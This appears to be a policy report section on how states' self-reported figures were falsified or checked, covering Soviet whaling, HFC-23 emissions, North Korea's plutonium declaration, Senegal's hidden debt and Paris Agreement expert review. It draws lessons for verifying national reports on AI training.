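The Soviet Union reported taking 185,778 whales in 40 years of Antarctic whaling, but its fleets killed at least 338,336. The false reports began in 1948, and most other countries learned of them only in 1993. The evidence of false reporting is much less clear in a more recent case. China and India reported deep cuts in HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, after 2015, but air measurements soon showed emissions at a record high. In both cases, other states had to rely on self-reported figures, as they would with an unreviewed national AI report.

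### The Soviet fleet's secret logs

The whaling nations, including the Soviet Union, signed a convention in 1946 that created the International Whaling Commission. The Commission limited catches and banned the hunting of some species, but it relied on each country to report what its own ships had killed. Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception* describes how Soviet factory ships, which processed the whales that smaller boats caught, kept a secret log of the real catch alongside the official log that went to the Commission. In the 1966–67 season, the fleet of the *Sovetskaya Ukraina* killed 5,127 whales and reported 2,727.

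The state plan gave the fleets a strong reason to cheat. Moscow set yearly production targets, paid bonuses only to fleets that met them, and often raised the next target to match the last catch. After Yuri Mikhalev, a young biologist on the *Sovetskaya Ukraina*, and some colleagues complained, the authorities stopped Mikhalev's pay for eight months. The fisheries minister later asked the biologists what they would put in the Five-Year Plan in place of the whale products, and they had no answer.

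Mikhalev had seen a catch record falsified on his first voyage, in 1964. The fleet killed a Bryde's whale in the Gulf of Aden on its way south, and the senior biologist logged it as a sei whale, a similar species. He told Mikhalev that the KGB commissar on board had ordered the false entry. Bryde's whales live only in warm water, so an accurate entry would have shown that the fleet was hunting outside the Antarctic without permission.

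The Soviet Union also hid illegal catches by reporting too many whales of legal species. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* compares the reported figures for 1948–79 with the real ones, using industry reports that researchers found later:

| Species | Killed | Reported | Reported minus killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback whale | 7,334 | 4,680 | −2,654 |
| Blue whale | 1,621 | 858 | −763 |
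| North Pacific right whale | 681 | 11 | −670 |
| Gray whale | 172 | 24 | −148 |
| Bowhead whale | 145 | 0 | −145 |
| Sei whale | 7,698 | 11,363 | +3,665 |
| Fin whale | 14,167 | 15,445 | +1,278 |
| Sperm whale | 153,686 | 132,505 | −21,181 |

Excluding sperm whales, the fleets killed 31,818 animals of these seven species and reported 32,381, a difference of less than 2%. A reviewer who knew the true total would have found the Soviet figure slightly too high, and might have thought the country was being cautious. Reporting extra sei and fin whales probably also helped to explain where the oil and meat had come from.

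### Inspectors and ignored warnings

Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets on most voyages. With occasional exceptions, they helped the crews meet their targets and ignored illegal catches. Alexei Solyanik, who commanded two of the fleets and was responsible for some of the worst killing, had his son as a whaling inspector. Mikhalev later gave evidence of the falsified data to a commission that a deputy fisheries minister had set up, but its report blamed nobody.

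Outsiders had some clues. The Soviet Union added factory ships to its Antarctic fleet from the end of the 1950s, when other whalers were talking about cutting back. For years it also blocked a plan to put independent observers on whaling ships.

The Soviet Union also made mistakes. Scientists used to fire numbered steel tags into whales, and crews who found a tag while butchering a whale would report its number, which showed how far the whale had travelled. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding one tag in a sperm whale and another in a fin whale. According to the Commission's records, scientists had fired both into humpbacks. Some people attributed this to copying errors, which was a reasonable explanation for two tags.

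Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist and the leading authority on humpbacks, had better evidence. He calculated how fast two humpback populations were dying and found that the reported catches were far too small to explain the deaths. In a 1965 paper he concluded that somebody was illegally killing large numbers of them. He named no country but mentioned the two tags. Clapham and Ivashchenko found that nobody at the Commission followed up on his conclusion.

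By then two Soviet fleets had killed 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. The population crash forced whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand to close.

### Records in a basement

A chance conversation exposed the false Soviet catch figures. In 1992 Peter Best, a South African biologist, complained that he had too few right whale fetuses to study. An American colleague, Robert Brownell, mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, the Russian president's science adviser, who offered data on several hundred fetuses. International rules had protected right whales since 1935, so no legal catch could have produced so many. Soviet fleets turned out to have killed more than 3,000 southern right whales.

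In December 1993, Yablokov told a conference in Texas about the illegal whaling. Four former Soviet whale biologists, including Mikhalev, then searched for the real records. The Soviet Union had reported killing 2,710 humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere but had actually killed more than 48,000. Researchers now estimate that it killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide, somewhat fewer than they first thought.

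The records existed because officials and scientists needed true figures for their own work. The records survived partly because individuals kept them. Dmitry Tormosov, one of the four biologists, hid data on more than 57,000 whales in his basement for decades.

### How the Soviet data exposed Japan's figures

Tormosov's records also helped to expose false reports from Japan. The Commission allowed whalers to take female sperm whales only if they were at least 11.6 metres long, and few grow to that length. *Study suggests Japan falsified catch lengths of sperm whales* (Yirka, 2016) reports that Clapham and Ivashchenko compared the true lengths from one Soviet fleet with the lengths Japan reported for the same years in the Southern Hemisphere. Before 1972 the Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, of which 153, or 2.8%, were long enough. Japan reported 5,799 females and gave a legal length for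 5,686 of them, about 98%.

For its figures to be true, Japan's fleet would have had to find 37 times as many legal-sized females as the other fleet in a catch of about the same size. That gap seems too large to be plausible, even if the fleets hunted in different places or picked their targets differently. The reported lengths were also suspiciously bunched, with 88.5% between 11.6 and 12.0 metres, just above the limit.

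International observers joined the whaling fleets in 1972. Females longer than 11.5 metres then fell to 9.1% of the Japanese catch. The whales' actual lengths were unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so the most likely reason is that observers were now checking the measurements. Illegal Soviet catches continued even after the observers arrived.

### The missing HFC-23

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 12,690 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it instead of releasing it. China, which made 68% of the world's reported HCFC-22 in 2017, reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered its producers to burn the gas from October 2016.

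In *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020) first estimated global HFC-23 emissions from countries' reports. They multiplied each developing country's reported HCFC-22 production by the amount of HFC-23 that factories typically make per tonne, subtracted the HFC-23 that countries said they had destroyed, and added the emissions that rich countries reported. By this estimate, global emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes a year.

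They then compared this with measurements from five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. A simplified calculation shows how air samples give an emissions figure. One part per trillion of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes. In 2018 the concentration rose by 1.1 parts per trillion, to 31.1, so the atmosphere gained about 13,600 tonnes. The gas lasts some 228 years, so about 1,700 tonnes of the older stock also broke down that year. New emissions had to account for both the gain and the loss, which makes about 15,300 tonnes. Stanley and colleagues used a model that follows the gas between different parts of the atmosphere and got 15,900 tonnes, give or take 900, the highest figure on record.

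Later estimates moved the peak to 2019. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) estimates emissions at 17,300 tonnes that year and 14,000 in 2023. The Kigali Amendment extended the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to gases such as HFC-23. Since 2020 it has required members to destroy HFC-23 from certain chemical plants as far as practicable.

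The newest assessment for the Protocol, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (September 2026), gives measured emissions of about 14,000 tonnes a year for 2022 to 2024. Governments reported 1,003 tonnes for 2024, and other known sources bring the total to between 1,500 and 3,500. The panel writes that the difference, around 10,000 tonnes, "cannot currently be explained".

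Scientists have traced part of the gap to eastern China. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, used data from a station on the South Korean island of Jeju to estimate that the region released 5,600 tonnes in 2023. China had reported about 900 tonnes for the whole country. The difference accounts for roughly 40% of that year's global gap. The estimate does not show whether the gas came from factories that reported burning it or from a source that nobody had counted.

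Together, the regional estimates covered only 43% of global emissions in 2023. India, Russia, the United States, Mexico and Argentina have had no regional estimates since 2019, and the Jeju station does not pick up emissions from all of China.

### Deceit, error and incomplete coverage

A state deceives others when it knows the real figure and reports a different one. It makes an error when it believes the wrong figure it reports, perhaps because a factory's operators assumed that their incinerator never broke down. Coverage is incomplete when the report leaves out a source of emissions, either because the rules do not require it or because the government does not know about it. All three can produce the same gap between reported and measured figures.

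The Soviet misreporting was deliberate, since the fleets kept the true figures in a second log and a minister defended the killing. The Japanese lengths were also falsified on purpose, since honest measuring errors would have put some whales under the limit as well as over it. The comparison does not show how much the Japanese government knew.

The evidence on HFC-23 is weaker, and some of the smaller mismatches look fairly innocent. South Korea reported no emissions to the Protocol for 2023, while air measurements indicated 230 tonnes. Chip factories use HFC-23, and the Protocol's figures cover only by-product gas from certain chemical plants, so incomplete coverage may explain some of the gap. Australia instead reported about twice as much to the UN climate convention as scientists measured.

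Error could also plausibly explain why India reported zero emissions from five plants in 2023. Stanley and colleagues estimate that India had about 1,900 tonnes to destroy in 2017, and burning 99% of that would still have released about 19 tonnes. The reported zero may therefore reflect the counting method more than actual emissions. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel complains that governments do not describe their methods in enough detail to show that they all count the same way. It also doubts whether the reports include every source.

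Undeclared factories could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be very large. In 2023 plants generated about 2 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 they made. At that rate, hidden factories would have to make 500,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year to release 10,000 tonnes of HFC-23, which is more than 40% of reported world production in 2023. A smaller amount of hidden production, combined with incinerators that burned less than their owners reported, would be more plausible.

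The factories do seem to have destroyed a good deal of the HFC-23 they made. Emissions in 2023 were about half what Montzka and colleagues would expect if factories had released all of it, but still several times higher than the reports implied. Adam and colleagues conclude that countries destroyed less than they reported. That seems the most likely explanation for much of the gap, but it doesn't show whether governments knew the figures were false or passed them on from their factories in good faith.

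High emissions would not necessarily break the treaty either. The head of the Protocol's secretariat told Inside Climate News (*A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*) that its members have never defined "to the extent practicable" or set specific targets for reducing HFC-23. A precise duty would have made it much easier to tell a breach from a disappointing result.

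The timing of the gap suggests that outside checks made the figures more reliable. From 1995 to 2014, expected and measured emissions differed by an average of 700 tonnes a year, which is within the margin of error. For part of that period, a UN scheme let factories in developing countries sell credits for the HFC-23 they destroyed, once it had verified the destruction. The credits had stopped by the end of 2014, and the gap opened the following year. This does not prove that the end of the scheme caused the gap.

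Members of the Protocol discussed the gap again in Kigali in November 2026. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to voluntarily share estimates based on air measurements and asked for more scientific analysis. They could not agree on new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

### The traces that AI leaves

The false whaling figures lasted 45 years, while scientists published a clear contradiction of the HFC-23 reports within about five years. The main reason for the difference is that HFC-23 stays in the air for centuries, and anyone with the right instrument can sample it. The whalers cut up the carcasses at sea, and the Soviets held almost all the evidence that remained.

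AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where traces of everyone's activity mix and other countries can measure them. But a training run uses chips and electricity, and the companies that supply them may keep records. Outsiders can also question a model that is on public sale and compare its answers with the reported test scores, though they cannot do this with a model that a company uses only in its own offices. For every figure they request, the designers of a reporting system should therefore ask who, apart from the company and its government, would hold evidence if the figure were false. If nobody would, they should create such evidence, for instance by placing an observer on site, or treat the figure as unsupported.

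Reviewers could also look for figures that bunch just on the legal side of a limit, as was done with the whale lengths. If a rule applied above 10²⁶ operations and a country declared a dozen runs of 9.9 × 10²⁵, they would have good reason to ask for the logs. They should be careful about accusing anyone, though, because bunching is weaker evidence of false reporting here than it was for whales. A developer can honestly plan a training run to stay below a threshold.

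Old records are worth keeping for longer than most rules require. AI companies, like the Soviet fleets, need true figures to run their business, so an accurate log probably exists even when the report is false. If Tormosov had thrown his data away after five years, as California's rule for redacted documents would allow, nobody could have used it against the Japanese figures. A longer duty to keep records would cost little and might worry a manager thinking of falsifying a report. It would do less to stop a dangerous model, because the false report could be exposed long after the model had caused harm.

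Somebody must also be responsible for following up when reported figures conflict with other evidence. Chittleborough published his calculation 28 years before Yablokov's speech, and the Commission had the mismatched tag numbers in its own files. The Montreal Protocol's members have at least asked their scientists to re-examine the HFC-23 gap year after year. An AI agreement could go further by giving its review body a deadline for answering any outsider who shows that a reported figure is hard to believe, and the right to demand the original records from the state that reported it.

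## False declarations to nuclear inspectors and the International Monetary Fund

In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but by July inspectors had samples that contradicted this. Senegal's government understated its debts for 2019 to 2023, and staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, visited throughout those years without finding the missing loans. Both bodies had experts inside the reporting country, unlike the whaling commission, which had relied on what countries sent it. The main difference between the IAEA and the IMF was what their experts could examine.

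### Plutonium that did not match its waste

A nuclear reactor turns some of the uranium in its fuel into plutonium. To extract it, a plant dissolves the used fuel rods and separates the plutonium chemically, which leaves a large volume of radioactive waste. Each round of this work is called a campaign. North Korea said it had run only one, in 1990, on damaged rods from a small reactor at Nyongbyon, its main nuclear site.

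Inspectors could test this account because plutonium's mix of isotopes, which are forms of different weight, depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. The longer it stays, the larger the share of heavier isotopes. A little plutonium also remains in the waste, with the same mix. If North Korea's account was true, the isotope mix in the plutonium should have matched the mix in the waste, and both should have fit the time the rods had spent in the reactor.

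Plutonium-241 also helps to show when the plutonium was separated. It decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and a reprocessing campaign removes the americium that has already formed. Two years after separation, about 9% of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium, and after three years more than 13% has. A good laboratory can therefore distinguish plutonium separated in 1990 from plutonium separated in 1989.

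The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) explains that the plutonium in the samples was inconsistent with both the waste and the reactor history North Korea had given for the rods. In the IAEA (1993) briefing to the UN Security Council, Hans Blix, who then led the agency, compared the plutonium and the waste to "two gloves which don't match" and said there should be two more. These would be undeclared plutonium that matched the waste and waste, not yet seen by inspectors, that matched the declared plutonium. He also said the analyses suggested several reprocessing campaigns.

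Blix told the Council that states often make mistakes in their reports and usually clear them up. North Korea had resolved some minor discrepancies but could not explain the major ones. Its officials also said they had gone straight from separating a few grams in the 1970s to building a large plant, with no pilot plant in between.

The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing. "Whether there are grams or kilograms the analysis cannot tell," Blix said. The ratio of isotopes is the same in a drop from a small flask as in a drop from a full tank. The amount mattered because the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

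The volume of waste would have been a better guide to the amount of plutonium. Blix estimated that each kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste, so 90 grams would leave about 18 cubic metres and eight kilograms about 1,600. A state can hide a fist-sized lump of plutonium almost anywhere, but it needs a purpose-built store for 1,600 cubic metres of radioactive waste.

### Two sites the inspectors could not sample

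The IAEA had already learned of two places at Nyongbyon that might hold such waste. Two officials visited one of them in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building with military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction, which another party gave the agency, showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Later pictures of the other site showed a likely waste store being buried. The road to it had also been removed, and trees and shrubs had been planted.

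Blix first asked for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would find easier to accept. After months of fruitless talks, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea's safeguards agreement, which let the IAEA inspect its nuclear material, allowed a special inspection if the agency judged the country's information inadequate for its work, so Blix did not have to prove a breach first. The agency had never used this power at an undeclared site before.

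North Korea replied that the sites were military and objected that the IAEA had relied on a third party's information. The IAEA answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. It offered to discuss ways to protect military secrets as long as inspectors could take samples. Its board of member states saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and backed the request without a vote.

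On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. On 1 April the board found that North Korea had breached its safeguards agreement by refusing to cooperate, and referred the case to the Security Council. The board's only conclusion about the plutonium was that the agency could not verify that none had gone into weapons.

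The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes what happened next. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993 but allowed only limited inspections. In May 1994 it hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how long the rods had been inside, and so whether it had removed earlier ones. That October it agreed with the United States to freeze the plants in exchange for two power reactors, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In 2000 the agency estimated that verifying the 1992 declaration would still take three to four years of work, but North Korea never agreed to discuss that work. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002, left the treaty the next month and reported its first nuclear test in October 2006.

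The inspectors had therefore detected a false or incomplete declaration within about three months, 14 years before the test. They could not force open a building, and the governments backing them found no lasting way to do so either.

### The debts that IMF staff did not find

Senegal had been under IMF programmes since 2019. In June 2023 the IMF approved a new one worth about $1.8 billion. It paid out $770.5 million before stopping payments, according to SenePlus' *Le FMI mène sa contre-expertise*. IMF staff met ministers and officials, reviewed the budget and published analyses of whether Senegal could afford its debts.

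Bassirou Diomaye Faye became president in April 2024 and ordered an audit of the public finances. That September his government announced that the previous one had understated both deficits and debt. Each deeper check then found more:

| Date | Who produced the figure | Central government debt at the end of 2023, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | Previous government | About 74% |
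| September 2024 | New government, from its first review | 83.7% |
| February 2025 | Court of Auditors | 99.7% |
| August 2025 | Government, after a reconciliation by the audit firm Forvis Mazars | 111.0% |

The September figure comes from SenePlus' *Le grand dévoilement des comptes publics*. The IMF accepted the Court's findings in March (IMF, 2025) and reported the result of the Forvis Mazars exercise in August (IMF, 2025). The Court's total implied about $7 billion of hidden borrowing, according to The Citizen's *Senegal's billions in hidden debt, and why it is an IMF headache*. By November the estimate exceeded $11 billion. The IMF put all public-sector debt at 132% of GDP at the end of 2024, according to Africanews' *IMF mission to Senegal ends without new lending programme* (2025).

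The percentage has since fallen because Senegal revised its GDP estimate upwards, by 20% for 2025, and not because it repaid debt. The Republic of Senegal's *First presentation under the IMF’s Good Offices* (2026) puts public debt at the end of 2024 at about 112% of the new GDP figure.

After its first look at the new figures, the IMF (2024) found that most of the extra borrowing had gone into investments paid for with foreign loans and local bank credit. FinDevLab's *Dette cachée du Sénégal*, an analysis of World Bank debt statistics, found that, except in 2023, Senegal had generally disclosed the foreign-funded projects and the loan amounts it had signed for, but not all the money it had then drawn. In 2023 alone, Senegal left about $2 billion in loan payments it had received out of its reports.

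### "We are not auditors"

Edward Gemayel, head of the IMF's Senegal team, spoke in March 2025 of a "shared responsibility" but insisted that his staff could not have suspected the false reporting. "We are not auditors," he said, as quoted in Afrique XXI's *Senegal's Hidden Debt and the IMF's Blind Spots*. He blamed "a very conscious decision to underestimate the debt stock", according to allAfrica's *IMF Chief Outlines Plan to Resume Grants to Senegal*. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* (2026) also says that the organisation relies on data from national authorities and is considering how to strengthen its checks.

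Critics reply that a competent reader of the figures would have seen the problem. In *What we learn from the new International Debt Statistics* (2025), the economist Martin Kessler asked how anyone could have missed such large loans. According to Afrique XXI, he gave the example that the loans Senegal signed between 2018 and 2023 came to 84% of GDP, while recorded payouts came to only 51%. This gap did not prove anything, because large building projects draw their loans slowly, but it was a good reason to ask the lenders how much they had paid out.

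Other critics point to the size of the sums. The Court's findings raised the average yearly deficit for 2019 to 2023 by 5.6% of GDP. Spending on that scale should affect bank lending, imports and construction. The economists Peter Doyle, a former senior IMF official, and Ndongo Samba Sylla argued that the IMF must have missed it "mission after mission" in four separate sets of accounts. The Bretton Woods Project's *Senegal’s hidden debt sparks questions about IMF’s oversight* also covers this criticism. Doyle (2025), in *La honte du FMI le Sénégal*, recalls that in 2024 the IMF forecast inflation of −13% for Senegal in one year and +42% in the next, although the country's currency is tied to the euro. He concludes that the staff were not paying attention even to their own numbers.

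An anonymous source told Afrique XXI that members of the IMF team did notice anomalies and reported them, but that at least one senior official deliberately ignored them. Some former officials suspect that Western governments wanted to protect a friendly president. The IMF denies that politics influenced its decisions, and Afrique XXI found no evidence that the IMF had knowingly concealed information.

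The IMF's defence is persuasive that a lying finance ministry is hard to catch, but less persuasive about how much the IMF missed. The World Bank (2026) finds that large upward corrections to past debt figures, like Senegal's, have been common in developing countries for 50 years, so a lender has good reason to check the borrower's figures with someone else.

### The misreporting case

When a country has borrowed from the IMF on the basis of false data, the IMF's board must either order it to repay the money early or grant a waiver, which lets the country keep the money and makes a new programme possible. Before the board takes up the case, IMF staff establish what was false and agree with the government on corrective measures. Senegal's measures include a single debt office, a central database of loans, an audit of unpaid bills and tighter control over spending commitments.

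Few observers expected early repayment, which would have punished the government that disclosed the problem. In October 2025 the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, praised the new authorities' "admirable commitment to transparency" (IMF, 2025). But the IMF had frozen the old programme, and the case was still unresolved in June 2026, when the IMF welcomed the plan for a single debt office but wanted "further decisive action".

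On 1 September 2026 Senegal and IMF staff agreed on a new three-year loan of about $2.2 billion. Reuters (2026), in *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement*, reported that the deal required Senegal to seek a restructuring of its debts and needed the board's approval. Africanews (2026), in *Senegal and IMF agree new $2.2 billion loan programme*, reported that the IMF also still wanted corrective measures to support the waiver. On 12 November, more than two years after Senegal came forward, the loan was still unapproved. Ncube (2026), in *IMF Says Senegal Must Finish Budget for Loan*, reported the IMF as saying that Senegal first had to complete its budget framework, fix the hidden-debt issues and secure financing from its partners.

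### Why the samples worked

North Korea chose which plutonium and waste to show the inspectors, but it could not easily change the isotopes in them. To support a false declaration, it would have had to make the two materials match each other, the reactor's history and a date in 1990 so closely that the IAEA's laboratories could not detect a discrepancy.

The IMF compared a government's figures with other figures, many of which came from the same government. Agreement between figures from the same source is weak evidence that they are accurate, because a finance ministry that leaves a loan payment out of its debt report can also leave it out of its budget report.

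Reviewing documents can still work if somebody outside the government holds a copy. The IMF's *Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes* (2026), an assessment of Senegal's statistics, attributes a significant improvement in the debt data partly to reconciliation with all the creditors, in which auditors compared the government's list of debts with what the lenders said it owed them. In principle, the IMF could have pressed for the same exercise in 2020.

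### What AI reviewers should ask for

Like the IMF, a team reviewing a national AI report could easily see only what had been prepared for it, even after spending a week with a developer, interviewing helpful engineers and reading a tidy spreadsheet of training runs. Reviewers should be able to pick some of the evidence themselves. For example, they might choose a few weeks of the year at random and ask for the original job records and the copies of the model saved in those weeks.

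Computer records are easier to falsify than plutonium because their owner can rewrite them. Checking a declaration against outsiders' records, as with Senegal's creditors, may therefore be a better model for AI than testing physical samples, as in North Korea. Reviewers could ask chip makers how many chips they delivered to a developer and cloud companies how much computing power they rented to it, then compare the totals with the developer's own figures. This would help less with a company that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres, since fewer outsiders would hold matching records.

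National auditors can also reach records that foreign visitors cannot. Senegal's Court of Auditors documented in one report what IMF staff had missed over years of visits. It had not done so earlier, although the law required an audit at the start of each presidential term. Financial Afrik's *Sénégal situation macroéconomique et perception du risque pour les investissements* (2025) notes that the Court found the required steps had not been taken in 2019, and raises the question of whether the Court itself should have demanded them. The IMF says that, apart from the start-of-term audit, Senegal had no specific mechanism for checking public debt systematically, and it now recommends regular audits. States could agree to have an independent national body audit their AI reports every year or two, regardless of when elections are held.

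Changes of government exposed both the Senegalese debts and the Soviet whale catches. An incoming government has little reason to protect its predecessor's false figures and may gain from revealing them. An AI agreement could encourage disclosure by promising any government that corrects an earlier report lenient treatment within a fixed time. Senegal's long wait is less encouraging to future governments. Such a promise would help little where the same party stays in power for decades, so reviewers there would depend more on their own evidence.

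An inadequate explanation is enough for the IAEA to seek a special inspection, and the same test could give an AI review team the right to follow up an anomaly. If the team found 20% more computing in the suppliers' records than in the national report, it could first send the government a written question with a deadline. If the answer did not explain the gap, the team could request specific records or a visit to a particular data centre, and report any refusal to the member states. If the government claimed that the site was military, the team should discuss how to protect the secrets there, as the IAEA offered to do, rather than end the inquiry.

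The agreement would also need a rule against destroying evidence, since North Korea removed the fuel from its reactor while inspectors were still asking about the reactor's history. Once reviewers raise a question about a training run, the developer should have to keep every log and saved copy of the model until the reviewers close the question. Deleting them should itself count as a breach, because otherwise a company with something to hide will be better off deleting them and apologising later.

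## How expert review works under the Paris Agreement

Governments in the Paris Agreement must report on their climate pledges every two years, and teams of outside experts then review the reports. These experts have far weaker powers than the IAEA had in North Korea. They can visit a country only with its consent, and they can ask for documents but cannot require the country to provide them.

Governments adopted the rules in December 2018 as decision 18/CMA.1, the UNFCCC's *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). The UNFCCC is the UN climate convention, and its permanent staff, the secretariat in Bonn, organises the reviews. A country's report contains an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions and describes its progress towards its target. Rich countries also report the help they have given poorer ones. The first reports were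 due by the end of 2024, though the least developed countries and small island states may choose what to report and when.

### The reviewers and the formats

Governments, and sometimes international organisations, nominate experts to a UNFCCC roster. Nominees must complete a training programme before they can serve. The secretariat picks a team for each report, with a specialist for every major source of emissions and, if possible, someone who speaks a language of the country. It tries to balance developed and developing countries, regions, and men and women. Two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, coordinate the questions and are responsible for the quality of the work. The same team cannot review a country twice in a row.

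Experts serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Many seem to have government jobs at home, since the lead reviewers have asked countries to release experts from domestic duties for an entire review.

A review can take one of four formats. In an in-country review, the team spends a week in the country. UNFCCC's *Technical Experts Reviews of Biennial Transparency Reports under the Enhanced Transparency Framework* (2026) lists, for example, the review of the European Union's report, which took place in Brussels from 17 to 21 February 2025. In a centralised review, the team meets in one place and may cover several countries. In a desk review, the experts work from their own countries. In a simplified review, the secretariat checks only the emissions inventory, in a year when no full report is due.

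A country has to host a visit for its first report and for at least two reports in any ten years, including the one that shows whether it met its target. Developing countries that lack the capacity may choose a centralised review instead.

### The timetable

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Secretariat and country agree on dates | 14 weeks before the review week |
| Secretariat names the team | 10 weeks before |
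| Team sends its first questions | 4 weeks before |
| Country supplies information the team asks for | 2 weeks after each request |
| Team tells the country its draft findings | End of the review week |
| Team sends the country a draft report | 2 months after the review week |
| Country comments | 1 month after receiving the draft |
| Team finishes the report, which the secretariat publishes | 1 month after receiving the comments |
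| Final limit | 12 months after the process starts |

These steps add up to about seven and a half months. Developing countries may take three months to comment, which brings the total to nine and a half months. The secretariat can spread reviews over the two years between reports, so a country may wait some time for its review to begin.

The figures are already old when the review begins, because the latest year an inventory covers can be two years before the report. Emissions from 2024 might appear in a report submitted in December 2026 and in a review published at the end of 2027.

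### What reviewers may judge

Under paragraph 146 of the decision, reviewers check whether a country's report is consistent with the guidelines, consider the country's progress towards its target and any support it has given, and identify where its reporting could improve. They also help developing countries work out what training or resources they need. The review team makes a "recommendation" if a country has not followed a mandatory rule, and an "encouragement" if the rule was optional.

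Under paragraph 149, reviewers may not make political judgements or say whether a country's target, policies or financial support are adequate. They also may not question a developing country's claim that it needs an exemption because it lacks capacity.

The decision says that reviews must be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive". In practice, the review team helps the country improve its next report, visits only where it is invited, and imposes no penalty. The country sees the draft before anyone else and can object to it. A compliance committee may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a country's reports. But in May 2026, the lead reviewers were still helping the committee decide what that phrase means, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026).

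After the review, other governments can send written questions, which the country should answer at least a month before a public session at a UN climate meeting. Cogswell (2026) reports in *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* that the UK has had to explain how it would achieve the remaining emissions cuts needed for its targets. Cogswell describes the questions as non-confrontational. A country whose report is more than a year late can still be questioned at a session.

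### The confidentiality rules

Paragraph 31 lets a country enter the letter C, for confidential, where an emissions figure would reveal a secret. Other codes include NO, for an activity that does not occur in the country, and NE, for emissions that nobody has estimated. A reader can therefore tell a confidential figure from a zero or a missing estimate.

Under paragraph 47, countries report in as much detail as possible but may combine figures to protect business and military information. If only one factory in a country makes a certain chemical, its emissions figures could reveal how much it produces, so the government might combine them with those of other factories.

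Paragraph 164 lets a country mark as confidential any material it shows to reviewers during the review, and the country should give its reasons. The review team and the secretariat must then keep the material confidential, even after the review ends.

The August 2025 Code of Practice in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025) lets only the country decide what is confidential. The country should document its reasons, for instance by naming the law that protects the information, but the Code does not let reviewers overrule the decision if those reasons are weak. Reviewers may ask for the detail behind an entry marked "C" (confidential), and the country may refuse.

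A country that agrees to show the review team secret papers during a visit can keep possession of them and have its officials supervise while the team reads. The team may summarise the discussion, leaving out the secrets. In a centralised or desk review, the country sends the papers through an encrypted system. Only people who need the papers for the review may see them, and they may not keep copies.

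The secretariat keeps a register of what it receives, listing the year, country, subject and category of information. The published review may not contain anything confidential. The secrecy has no fixed end date. If somebody asks for the papers after 20 years, the secretariat will first seek the country's consent.

Experts must declare any conflict of interest and sign a confidentiality agreement before they join a team. The standard example of a conflict is having helped write the report under review. If a conflict comes to light later and the expert cannot move to another review, they can stay on the team but may not see or discuss confidential material. Anyone who breaks the confidentiality agreement loses their place and may not take part in future reviews.

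The agreement also forbids experts to tell outsiders about their findings. A reviewer who saw a secret document that contradicted a published number could not warn other governments directly. The team could probably recommend that the country improve that part of its inventory, but it could not publish the secret information behind the recommendation.

### The record so far

Experts had carried out 112 reviews by November 2026, and 140 countries had filed their first reports. These figures come from a draft of UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), written during COP31, that year's UN climate conference in Antalya. Governments never adopted the decision (Bossi 2026, *COP31*), but that should not affect the figures. According to the same draft, 80 countries had taken part in the public questioning. Cogswell had counted nearly 50 shortly before the conference, which included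 another round of questioning.

The reviews require many experts. According to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*, the 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025 involved more than 300 experts. The 29 reviews in the first half of 2025 required 225, or about eight per review.

Published reviews have been slower to appear. UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025) counted 40 completed reviews at the end of September 2025 but only 11 published review reports. At least 32 of the 40 reviews had been completed by the end of May, so many teams or countries had probably overrun the usual four months for drafting and comments, although some developing countries were entitled to six. By 31 May 2026, 91 countries outside the convention's list of industrialised states, a group that includes the developing countries, had filed reports, but only 17 reviews of those reports had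 been published (UNFCCC, 2026).

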